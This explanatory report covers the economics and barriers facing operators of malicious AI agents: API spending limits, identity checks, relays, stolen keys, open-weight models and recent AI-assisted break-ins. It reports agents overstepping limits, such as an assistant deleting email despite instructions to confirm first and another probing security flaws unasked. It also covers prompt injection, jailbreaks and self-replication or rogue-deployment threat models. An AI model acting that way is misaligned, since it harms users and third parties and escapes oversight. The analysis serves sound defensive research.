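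The results may also understate what agents can do. AISI thought that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve them. Many real targets are also much easier than Zero Energy. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of the summer 2026 incidents where models under test reached real systems, they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A break-in of that kind might cost far less than $168.

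In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, some with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. At that rate, an operator would have paid for more than three long attempts, on average, to get one success. By December, one attempt was enough to succeed against a strongly defended network.

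Cheap open-weight models may not be able to do the same yet. In 2025 they trailed frontier models by 6 to 10 months in AISI's hacking tests. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI warned that this was not evidence of whether open-weight models would match the frontier models' more recent jumps.

### The cost of doing harm

A thousand break-ins at the median price would cost $168,000, and a thousand agents working at that pace all month would cost nearly $8 million. A thousand of the example agents, which mostly check whether anything has happened, would cost about as much as a used car. Neither budget measures how much harm the agents would do. The 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh, for example, was roughly 1,500 tokens, which would cost about six cents to generate even at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, though the research would have cost somewhat more.

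Harm doesn't immediately follow when a capability becomes cheap. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, but Martin reported that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

Some of an operator's costs, such as accounts, don't fall when token prices do. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent sends one unwanted message per run, that each account costs $5, and that the messaging service bans an account after 50 messages. The account adds 10 cents to the cost of each message. A run of the example agent on V4.1 Flash costs about 0.4 cents off-peak, so each message costs about 10.4 cents. Halving the price of tokens would save the operator about 2%. If the service instead banned accounts after 25 messages, the cost per message would almost double.

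Age is the hardest quality to add to an account. An operator can open many accounts in a day, but has to wait five years for a five-year-old account, or else buy or steal one. Services and people often treat new accounts with more suspicion for this reason. Language models can't shorten the wait, but they weaken age as a signal somewhat, because an agent can keep an account looking active while it ages.

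Reputation takes time too, and it depends on other people. A programmer whose work a project has accepted for years will get a more generous reading than a stranger. MJ Rathbun was a stranger, as were the invented identities that failed to win over a maintainer in AISI's tests. An operator with a thousand agents could have them praise one another, but if someone connects the accounts, they may all lose their reputations at once.

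An operator can run a thousand agents on one payment card, but then one blocked payment stops all of them. Giving each agent its own card avoids this, but cards and bank accounts can usually be traced to someone who has passed an identity check, and few operators can find a thousand such people. An operator committing fraud also needs an account to receive money, and a bank can freeze that account after the first complaints.

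Victims' limited attention constrains some attacks, while others do harm by using it up. A scammer has to hold someone's attention to win their trust. If thousands of agents compete for the same people, each message will probably get less notice and more suspicion, so each agent will earn less. A flood of poor code submissions doesn't depend on trust, and it does harm even if every submission is rejected, because maintainers still have to review them. If a thousand agents each sent one submission a day and each took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take about 167 hours a day.

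Break-ins depend least on old accounts, reputation or persuasion, and the Zero Energy agents worked without any of them. Anyone repeating the attack on a real company would still need a way to profit from it, but the scarcest input might be the model itself, because AISI tested versions with their safeguards off, which are not sold to the public.

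## What stands between a stranger and a capable model?

An operator can get a capable model by opening an account with the company that runs it, paying a relay, using somebody else's key or server, or downloading an open-weight model. An official account is the easiest route for most purposes. It costs a few dollars to start, and the strictest checks apply to people who want help with hacking.

### Opening an account

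OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let new customers start cheaply but cap their monthly spending. At OpenAI, a customer who has bought $5 of credit can spend up to $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*. The cap rises automatically to $5,000 after $100 of purchases and to $200,000 after $500. Anthropic's standard caps also start at $500 and end at $200,000, but new customers may start lower while they build up a usage history. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes this lower start as a way to prevent fraud and abuse.

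Google asks for contact information, a payment method and usually a first payment of at least $10. As of August 2026, Google's *Billing* also listed a wait after the first payment of three days for the second paid tier and 30 days for the third.

| Company | First standard paid limit, per month | Highest standard limit, per month | How a customer reaches the highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 | $200,000 | Buys $500 of credit in total |
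| Anthropic | $500 | $200,000 | Builds a usage history in good standing |
| Google | $250 | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | Pays $1,000 and waits 30 days |

The customer still has to pay for every token, so these limits matter most to someone with money or a stolen card. The example agent in the cost estimates above wakes every half hour. OpenAI's $500 limit would cover one such agent on GPT-6.2 Astra or 138 on the small GPT-6 Luna. The $5,000 limit would cover a thousand on Luna, and the $200,000 limit would cover nearly 700 on Astra.

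OpenAI also limits how fast a customer can send requests, but that would hardly slow this fleet. A thousand of the example agents, spread evenly over the half hour, would use about 700,000 tokens a minute, and OpenAI allows a million a minute on its Astra models at the lowest paid tier. The company advises developers to consider offering automated social media posting only to customers they trust, but this offers little protection when the developer is also the customer.

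Identity checks are less common than payment checks. In April 2025, OpenAI planned to require a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted certain future models, as reported by Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*. The current rule is looser than that sounds. OpenAI "may ask" for verification before a customer can use certain products, features or models, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, which doesn't list them. People who fail the check keep whatever access they already had. The company also asks users for identification "occasionally" to confirm that they are eligible for its services, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

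*Identity verification on Claude* says Anthropic is introducing identity checks for "a few use cases", and that customers may face one when they try to use certain capabilities or during a routine review. Anthropic and OpenAI both want the original physical document, such as a passport, and may ask for a selfie. Businesses have to supply registration details, which OpenAI may compare with official records.

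OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This makes a ban harder to get around, because an operator who loses a verified account needs another person's passport to get a new one. If the provider never asked for a passport, the operator may need only a new email address and another way to pay. The rule doesn't limit the number of agents, because a thousand of them can share one account.

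Providers also refuse customers in some countries. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not offer direct access from China, Russia or Iran, and that Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. These blocks serve legal and security purposes, but a person's location is a poor guide to what they intend to do with an agent. The blocks exclude a physics student in Tehran but not a scammer in a supported country. They have also helped to create the market for relays.

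### Verified access for hacking

The public versions of the strongest models refuse much hacking work. Providers relax some of those refusals for vetted customers, because network defenders need to study attacks.

Anthropic and OpenAI at first differed on how many people should get access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI wanted to make its tools widely available to defenders and asked for more verification at each higher level of access. OpenAI became more cautious after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, Fortune (2026) reported.

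OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can apply for the lower one, Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and some other models. Blue alone doesn't remove the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can't apply for the higher tier, Red, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and some models built for security work. OpenAI requires a separate approval for the newest of those security models, GPT-6 Cyber, and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. A large contract does not guarantee entry.

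This means users must pass an organisational review before they can get anything close to the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that broke into Zero Energy. Even Red customers get a model with some safeguards, whereas the model in that test had none against hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which a vetted individual can use with fewer refusals, failed the same test.

Anthropic has widened its programme considerably since April. Approved individuals can now use Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model in the line it once restricted to those 40 organisations. Anthropic requires them to have a paid plan and limits them to Defense Access, the lowest of three levels. Its *Cyber Verification Program* reserves the other two for organisations. Anthropic reviews new applicants for the highest level together with the US government. It considers whether a government could force a customer to hand over its access, and is more cautious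 about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Google's programme is for organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google checks applicants' security history and record of ethical work, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, and participants may give access only to their own security teams.

All three companies forbid customers to resell this access. A vetted customer could still misuse it or have it stolen, which is presumably why the programmes have so many rules about logins and record-keeping. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse.

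These programmes do very little about harms other than hacking. MJ Rathbun's operator did not need verified access to generate 1,100 words about Scott Shambaugh. Someone who wanted to flood a code project with bad submissions or send thousands of unwanted messages would not need it either.

### What relays sell

Customers who buy access through a relay don't need an official account, so if the provider checks anyone's identity, it checks the relay operator's. Providers' terms prohibit this kind of resale. Customers have ordinary reasons to use relays, including lower prices, easier payment and access from a blocked country.

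Zhang and colleagues studied relays, which they call shadow APIs, after noticing that other researchers relied on them. They began with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used language models through a provider's programming interface. Of these, 21 used at least one relay. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. In total, they identified 17 services, which appeared in 187 academic papers.

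Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results. An operator who depends on a relay may therefore lose access to it, along with any prepaid balance.

Between September and December 2025, the team closely tested three of the services, trying eight models on each. To check each model's identity, it compared the answers with known "fingerprints" of different models. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) failed the check. In tests where the researchers knew which model was answering, the method was right 96% of the time.

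Some of these 11 mismatches may not be fraud. In four, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, from the same company, and a relay trying to cheat customers would have little reason to make that swap. In two others, a service sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet scored within eight percentage points of the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, which a model that small would be very unlikely to do. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the relay may have swapped the model only some of the time.

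Other results are harder to explain away. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but about 37% through each of the three relays. Its fingerprint was correct on all three relays, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that they used the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money.

There is little evidence that relays also remove a model's refusals. When Zhang and colleagues tried to jailbreak Gemini 2.5 Flash, its answers through the relays were less harmful than those through Google in every comparison. With other models, the answers through relays were sometimes more harmful and sometimes less.

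*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tests newer models and more services. The researchers bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 relays, ten of which charged less than the official price and ten the same or more. They count any service between a customer and a provider as a relay, so some of the 20 may be closer to routers.

For each model, the researchers picked 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models tended to get wrong. They asked each question five times, through the relay and through the official service. Seven of the ten low-price relays gave noticeably different results from the official model, compared with two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the link between price and quality is plausible but not firmly established. Zhang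 and colleagues found no such link on their three services.

Some of the differences were large. One cheap relay got 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions right, while the official service got all of them. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine services that had differed still did, and two others now did too, so a relay's quality may change from week to week. As in the earlier study, the tests don't show why a relay differs. It could be using a cheaper model, added instructions or changed settings.

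The test can also miss substitution: in a simulation where GPT-6 Luna secretly answered a quarter of the questions meant for GPT-6 Astra, the test flagged it only 4% of the time. Substitution on that scale would matter more to an agent than to someone asking single questions, because if a relay swapped the model in a quarter of calls at random, about 94% of ten-call runs would include at least one step by the weaker model.

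Relays may also inflate the bill. Five of the 20 reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. On one question that OpenAI counted as 36 tokens, three relays reported more than 4,400. The relays may have added hidden instructions or changed the count. Wu and colleagues could check the charges at only one of the five, and it billed for the extra tokens. An extra 60,000 tokens would quadruple the input for an agent that sends 20,000 a call, although most of that surplus was cached text, which is cheaper.

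The operator also risks having the agent redirected, because a relay that can read a request can also change it. Four relays returned tool-use requests even though the researchers had forbidden tool use, but this did not recur in the second round. The researchers found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and setup requests. They did not test long conversations or agents holding real passwords, and Wu and colleagues cite another study that did find malicious edits in agents' traffic.

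We can't estimate the size of the relay market from either study. Zhang and colleagues could find only services whose addresses appeared in public code, mostly code for academic papers, and scammers have no reason to publish their code. Wu and colleagues found candidates through chatbots' recommendations, community lists and English-language searches, and stopped when they had about ten in each price group, so the total of 20 was their own choice. They also left out relays that required cryptocurrency, a large deposit or a language other than English, and sent every request from the United States.

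For the same reason, "seven out of ten" can't be taken as the share of all cheap relays that behave differently. The studies also don't count customers or requests, and a single large relay could carry more traffic than the other 19 together. The providers can at least see unusual accounts, so they are better placed to estimate the total.

The studies show that the barrier can be low. Most relays in the November sample let individuals sign up on their own with a deposit of $15 or less, paid by card or PayPal. This leaves a payment record with the relay and the payment company, but not with the model provider. Some relays police their customers. One disabled three of the researchers' keys after the model refused a request on safety grounds, perhaps to protect the relay's own account.

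### Stolen keys and unprotected servers

An API key works for whoever holds it. Someone who steals one can use the owner's models, spending limit and good standing, and the charges go to the owner. If the owner has bought a total of $500 of credit from OpenAI, the limit could be as high as $200,000 a month, although the thief would be stopped sooner if the account ran out of prepaid credit or the owner had set a lower limit. The thief doesn't have to pass the identity check, because the owner has already passed it.

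Keys leak in ordinary ways, such as when developers leave them in code. Wu and colleagues cite research that found keys in mobile apps' traffic and in add-ons for agents. They also mention a flaw in LiteLLM, a program for managing access to many models, that could expose every key it holds. A relay built on such software could expose its customers' keys even if its operator meant no harm.

A stolen key is hard to rely on for weeks, since the owner can cancel it as soon as an odd charge appears. Providers are also making keys for the riskiest kinds of access less useful to thieves. In Anthropic's hacking programme, keys at the Defense level expire every seven days, and participants have to stop using them by 15 December 2026. The approved address list for GPT-6 Cyber prevents a copied key from working from the thief's computer.

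Some people who run an open-weight model on their own machine leave it open to the internet without a password, often by mistake. A stranger who finds the server can use it without an account or payment. They mostly gain free hardware, because the model is usually one they could have downloaded anyway. The server may be slow, and access ends when the owner switches it off or notices the problem. Stolen keys are more serious for a provider because they can give access to the strongest closed models.

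### Downloading a model

With an open-weight model, no provider can check the operator's identity or close their account, but the operator has to accept a less capable model. As a rough guide to the difference, the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in hacking during 2025. If that gap still held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in autumn 2026, in the spring or summer of 2027. The institute's warning about more recent jumps applies here too, so it could take longer.

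The gap also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The two scored almost the same on PhD-level science questions, at 43% and 45%, but on competition mathematics the open model scored 3% and OpenAI's scored 14%. Both models are old now, but the results still show that a small model can nearly match a closed one on one test and fall well behind on work that takes many steps of reasoning. That difference may not matter to an operator who only wants a lot of passable messages.

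Hardware is the other cost. A model consists of numbers called parameters, and to run quickly it has to fit in the machine's memory. A rough estimate is:

> memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Operators often compress models to about four bits per parameter, which slightly reduces their quality. A model with 9 billion parameters then needs about 4.5 gigabytes of memory, plus some room for the conversation, and runs on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the largest open-weight models, needs around 500 gigabytes, which means a server with several data-centre chips. Few people own such a server, and renting one requires an account with a cloud company.

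Many operators will find it simpler to pay a company that hosts open-weight models. At the prices given above, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about $6 a month for the example agent, so buying hardware offers little benefit except privacy. The host can inspect requests and suspend accounts much as the provider of a closed model can, but the operator can choose among many hosts for the same model.

Open-weight models are usually trained to refuse some requests. These refusals can work well enough when someone uses the model as released, but anyone with the files can remove them by training the model further, which takes a tiny fraction of the effort that went into making it. People also share altered copies, so one skilled person can remove the refusals for everyone else.

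The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the files or repair copies that others have downloaded. A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers with separate software, and ban customers who misuse it. Once a model is on the operator's own machine, the training is the only one of these safeguards left, and the operator can change it.

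### Which operators do the barriers deter?

Careless operators will pass almost every check, because they have a card in their own name, usually live in a supported country and have no reason to fear showing a passport. The spending limit is the barrier most likely to help with them, since it stops a runaway agent even if nobody is watching it. But a $500 limit is a weak safeguard, because it is enough to run more than a hundred agents on a cheap model. A careless operator would be safer with a much lower limit of their own, which all three companies let them set.

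Identity checks probably deter opportunistic operators most. Someone who wants revenge or easy money may not want to hand over a passport and a selfie first, and after a ban they would need another person's documents. But OpenAI and Anthropic ask for these documents only in certain cases, so an opportunist with an ordinary task may never be asked. One who is asked can fairly easily switch to a relay, if they are willing to risk poor answers and a service that disappears.

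Determined operators can get past payment checks, regional blocks and bans with enough money and time. For harassment, spam and most fraud, an open-weight model is likely to be good enough, and the official providers' controls can't stop them from using one. Hacking is different for now because open-weight models lag behind the providers' most capable ones. Providers vet applicants before relaxing the safeguards on those models, and they generally reserve the highest levels of access for organisations. A determined attacker therefore has to deceive the reviewers, take over a vetted customer's access, get around the public version's safeguards or wait for open-weight models to catch up. The first three are difficult, but waiting takes only patience, so verified access mainly gives defenders some months to repair their systems.

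An agent without an operator depends on a payment that somebody has already set up. Google stops serving requests when a prepaid balance reaches zero, and unused credit expires after 12 months, so an abandoned agent on a Gemini model should stop within about a year unless automatic top-ups are on. Google offers these and recommends them to avoid interruptions. With top-ups on, the agent could keep running until the card expired or somebody noticed the charges.

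## What harm have unsupervised and malicious agents done so far?

Before autumn 2026, most of the public evidence on harmful agents came from laboratory tests and isolated incidents, such as MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. Governments then began to report break-ins by people using agents, which are now the best-documented cases. Other cases involve fraud, stolen computing power, agents that a stranger installed on people's machines, and assistants that did damage while carrying out an innocent request.

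### Break-ins

In late September 2026, cyberattacks had not yet visibly increased. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The attackers were using agent frameworks built for security testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack it and report the weaknesses. The NCSC said AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It attributed this largely to the spread of these frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

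None of the weaknesses were new, and attackers could already get everything the agents' tools gave them. But the agents searched more thoroughly than people do, immediately learned from failed attempts and cost little to run against many targets. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that some attacks caused downtime, while others left a foothold in the network for a person or an agent to use later.

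The NCSC thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But many organisations neglect the basics, and have avoided the consequences partly because attackers had limited time. An agent may now take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The attacks also produced a lot of suspicious activity, which made them easy to detect. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also found that agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. Investigators rely on such traces to recognise an agent's work, so they may miss an agent that leaves fewer of them or mistake it for a person.

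The FBI has issued two warnings. The first, on 13 November, concerned ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July that attackers had been misusing since at least August. The second, on 5 December, covered this class of tools as a whole. It described campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors, according to *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026). The FBI did not name any victims or culprits or announce any arrests (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but in its alert it did not give a number or separate attempts from successful break-ins.

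The European Commission is one of the few victims to have come forward. It detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later. This was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack involving an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline to protect them, which probably caused some of the disruption.

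Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data, and the European Commission knew of no ransom demand, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified the AI tool as ARTEX. The Commission did not name the tool and has not disclosed how closely people directed the attack.

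Technology and security companies have published more numbers than governments have. Krebs on Security (2026) reported Amazon's findings about one attacker, and Symantec described another attack in *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*. The Hacker News summarised two cases from Microsoft and CrowdStrike.

| Target | Reported by | Scale | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security appliances, early 2026 | Amazon, in Krebs on Security | More than 600 devices in at least 55 countries, over five weeks | One attacker with limited skills asked several AI services for tools and plans |
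| A US retailer, September 2026 | Symantec | One organisation | Attackers typed commands by hand, then switched to what appear to be AI-generated ones |
| Customers of the software company ConnectWise, October 2026 | Microsoft, in The Hacker News | Attempted logins to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud systems | A group aligned with the Chinese state ran the agents |
| Foreign ministries and others, October 2026 | CrowdStrike, in The Hacker News | More than 200 organisations targeted, malware planted at nine | A China-based group used ARTEX |

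In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents, according to The Hacker News. These were therefore cases of malicious people using agents to work faster, rather than agents acting unsupervised.

The number of targets is a poor measure of damage. In the CrowdStrike case, the attackers planted malware at nine organisations, fewer than 5% of those they targeted. That may still be worthwhile for the attackers if each attempt costs little and the nine include a foreign ministry. Speed may matter more to defenders than the success rate. In several of the ConnectWise attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, so a security team that checked its alerts once a day would have been too late.

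The attacker in Amazon's case gave up on well-defended systems and looked for easier ones, which supports the NCSC's view that good practice still works. The retailer case is the closest to a before-and-after comparison. On the first day, the attackers made typing errors, and security software stopped every malicious program they tried to run. The next day they submitted long, error-free scripts for almost two hours, and within minutes of switching to these scripts they were collecting passwords and moving through the network. AI probably made much of the difference, though the attackers also had a night to think about what had gone wrong.

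Symantec has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026, most of them in September. These are only one company's cases, but their timing matches the rise that the NCSC reported.

### An agent that looked for free models

Symantec also found an agent designed to work with much less supervision. Its researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looks like an unprotected AI service, and in summer 2026 the agent found it and tried to use it as its model. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the researchers obtained the agent's full instructions, because a framework has to send them to the model.

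The instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It was meant to find and break into other systems, steal passwords, install cryptocurrency-mining software and reinfect machines it had already compromised. It also looked for more unprotected models, because using them would save its operators money and help hide their identity.

The honeypot did not carry out any of the agent's commands, so 100,000 is the number of actions the designers allowed, not the number the agent took. Poireault reports no victims or earnings. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests in total from tens of thousands of addresses, but that traffic can't be attributed to this agent. There is therefore much less evidence of harm from the least supervised malicious agent on record than from the campaigns that people directed closely.

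In an earlier case, on 12 June 2026, the security company Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model to run an automated hacking tool. By then, researchers had found about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models, in more than 130 countries. Many of these servers probably run small models that would be poor at hacking. But an agent that can find a new server by itself loses little when one owner notices and shuts it out.

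### Agents installed without consent

In early 2026 an attacker slipped a malicious package into an official update of Cline, an AI coding assistant. The update installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent and gave it full access to each system, according to Krebs on Security. The attack began with a prompt injection, when an AI system that sorted incoming reports for Cline's developers followed instructions hidden in a report.

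Krebs on Security does not mention any damage by the installed agents. Most of them may have sat idle, because OpenClaw can do little until it has a model. This may limit harm less now, because since August OpenClaw's installer has looked for an AI subscription already on the computer.

Any rule that holds operators responsible for their agents would be hard to apply to this case. The attacker installed the agents on other people's computers, and the models would presumably have been billed to other people's accounts. The computers' owners had not chosen to run an agent and may not have known they had one, so an investigator who traced an agent to its machine would have found a victim rather than the attacker.

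### Damage by ordinary assistants

Some agents cause harm that nobody intended. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email anyway. Ordering it to stop from her phone didn't work, so she had to run to the computer to shut it down. Yue was an expert and was watching the agent at the time, so an operator who was asleep would presumably have lost more.

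Other agents have caused problems for people unconnected to their users. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s. When it met obstacles, it began testing for security flaws as another way to get the records, though nobody had told it to hack anything. Jack Cable, who co-wrote the research that uncovered this and other cases, called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary", but found it concerning that they happened at all.

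Many of the incidents that Sabin describes occurred while AI companies were testing models, including those that led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations. In many cases the agents reached only public databases and websites. The number of organisations notified is therefore not a count of victims or a basis for estimating how often a household assistant would do the same. Such cases usually do little harm, but they are also unlikely to be reported, because the website's owner may see only a few odd requests and the user may see only a correct answer.

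### A one-man fraud campaign

The clearest example of automated influence comes from a Russian speaker who ran a Telegram channel while posing as a patriotic American veteran. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* reconstructs his work in unusual detail from files he accidentally exposed. He persuaded Google's Gemini to ignore its safety training and used it to write posts, manage servers and guess passwords. Trend Micro thinks he wanted money rather than political influence, since the channel did not promote Russian interests and he called his followers a slang word for easy victims.

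The channel had about 17,000 subscribers. He obtained administrator passwords for 29 websites, got into at least one company and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets. He kept his costs close to zero by using 73 API keys that were probably stolen. Yet Trend Micro found only limited financial returns. His attempt to sell a cryptocurrency was disrupted before it earned much, and a chatbot meant to recruit more followers was not working when the researchers examined it.

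AI does not account for all 17,000 subscribers either. He opened the channel in 2021 and ran it by hand for more than four years before he started automating it in September 2025. Agents made it cheaper to produce posts for an audience he already had. An operator starting now would also have to find an audience, which is harder to automate than producing posts.

He normally approved each post before it appeared, but he could switch to publishing without review. After one 16-hour working session, he apparently slept for about nine hours. The program posted every 20 minutes all night, and the supposed veteran's English posts included Russian slang. When he woke and saw this, he had Gemini write a schedule that paused posting at night. A campaign can therefore move between close supervision and none within a day, which makes it hard to place on a scale of autonomy.

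We know about this case because the operator was careless with his files. Providers' threat reports describe others. More careful operators are less likely to appear in the record, so the known cases may overstate how common silly mistakes are in such campaigns.

### How many agents are there?

Nobody knows how much harm unsupervised and malicious agents have done so far, and the most widely quoted figure is misleading. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, launched on 28 January 2026 and soon had more than 1.5 million registered agents. People could watch but not take part, according to IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents*.

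Krebs on Security reported that those agents had posted more than 100,000 messages in less than a week. Even if each message came from a different agent, only about one agent in 15 had posted. The security company Wiz, which found Moltbook's database unprotected, counted about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Registering an agent cost almost nothing and a program could easily fill in the form, so the number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many were active.

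People were also involved in many of the posts. Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua University estimate that humans accounted for 54% of the activity. The estimate relies on timing, since an unattended OpenClaw agent runs on a schedule and irregular posting suggests that somebody stepped in. That person may have written the post or only told the agent what to write about, so the 54% is better understood as a measure of human involvement than of authorship. It also can't be used to correct the 1.5 million figure for agents, because a few busy accounts could produce most of the activity.

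Counts of attack tools have different problems. A search of web-crawl data from June to November 2026 found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels. About 90% of them first appeared after GitHub removed the tool on 8 October, so the removal did not stop it from spreading. The true number of attackers could be lower than 8,427, because researchers and authorised testers also run ARTEX. It could also be higher, because the count leaves out operators who kept their panels off the public internet, as a competent attacker would. The count also covers almost six months, so many of the panels may not have been running at the same time.

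Even a perfect count of agents would not be very informative, because agents do such different amounts of work. The example agent in the cost estimates above uses about 30 million tokens a month. The typical agent that broke into the UK's Zero Energy network used 73 million in about 15 hours. A thousand agents of the first kind might only check websites, while one of the second kind could take over a company's network. The numbers of operators and of people harmed would be more useful for policy, but neither is available.

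### Could an agent survive without its operator?

An abandoned agent can already run for months on a prepaid balance. It would be much harder to stop agents that earned enough money to keep running and made new copies faster than people shut them down. METR, a research group that tests how well AI models work on their own, examined this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024.

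In METR's scenario, agents first get out of human control, for example because somebody steals a model's files or a developer releases them. The agents then earn money, perhaps through fraud, and use it to buy more computing power and run more copies. Finally, they spread across many hidden locations so that the authorities can't shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It estimated that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud against businesses.

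That estimate shows that the money exists, but not that agents could get it. Human criminals already compete for it, and banks freeze accounts. Whether a population of agents grows depends on how its earnings compare with its losses:

> monthly growth rate = (income per copy − running cost per copy) ÷ cost of setting up a copy − share of copies shut down each month

Suppose, with invented figures, that each copy of an agent earns $12 a month, costs $10 to run and needs $20 worth of accounts to set up. Its $2 surplus pays for a tenth of a new copy each month. If hosts, banks and providers together shut down more than 10% of the copies each month, the population shrinks, even if they never catch every copy at once. But agents that use other people's machines and models have almost no running costs, so they could survive a higher rate of shutdowns.

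In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the abilities an agent would need to replicate itself. Its 65 tasks, in 20 groups, cover getting resources, copying a model's files out of a secure system, setting up copies on new machines and staying there. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine groups. Models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that lasted.

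In December 2025 the institute reported that models' success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These were simplified tests of separate steps, and a real agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, an agent would complete all four about 13% of the time. That figure would be higher if the agent could retry failed steps and lower if it had to avoid attention.

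The institute's Zero Energy results suggest that a lack of hacking skill may no longer hold back the best models. But the agents in that test did not have to stay in the network or copy themselves. They also ran on closed models whose files they did not have, and an agent in that position depends on the model's provider no matter how many machines it breaks into.

Open-weight models remove that dependence. They also make METR's first step unnecessary, because anyone can download the weights instead of stealing them. Agents can also keep running without paying by using exposed model servers. The agent that Symantec caught had several of the abilities in METR's scenario. It looked for models, attacked new machines and tried to mine cryptocurrency. But human operators wrote its instructions and would have collected the proceeds.

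No public case appears to show an agent supporting itself for long after its operator left. But persistence alone doesn't require much intelligence. The Conficker worm, a self-spreading program from 2008, remained on hundreds of thousands of computers years after its makers had stopped using it. Because it did not change, defenders could study it once and block it everywhere. An agent that adapted to each machine could be harder to remove, but it would also need a steady supply of computing power to run its model, which defenders could look for.

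### A forecast for early 2027

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, forecast in August 2026 that the best agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" by about the end of February 2027. In a rogue deployment, agents run secretly inside an AI company, on the company's own computers, for a long time. She did not predict that agents would actually do this.

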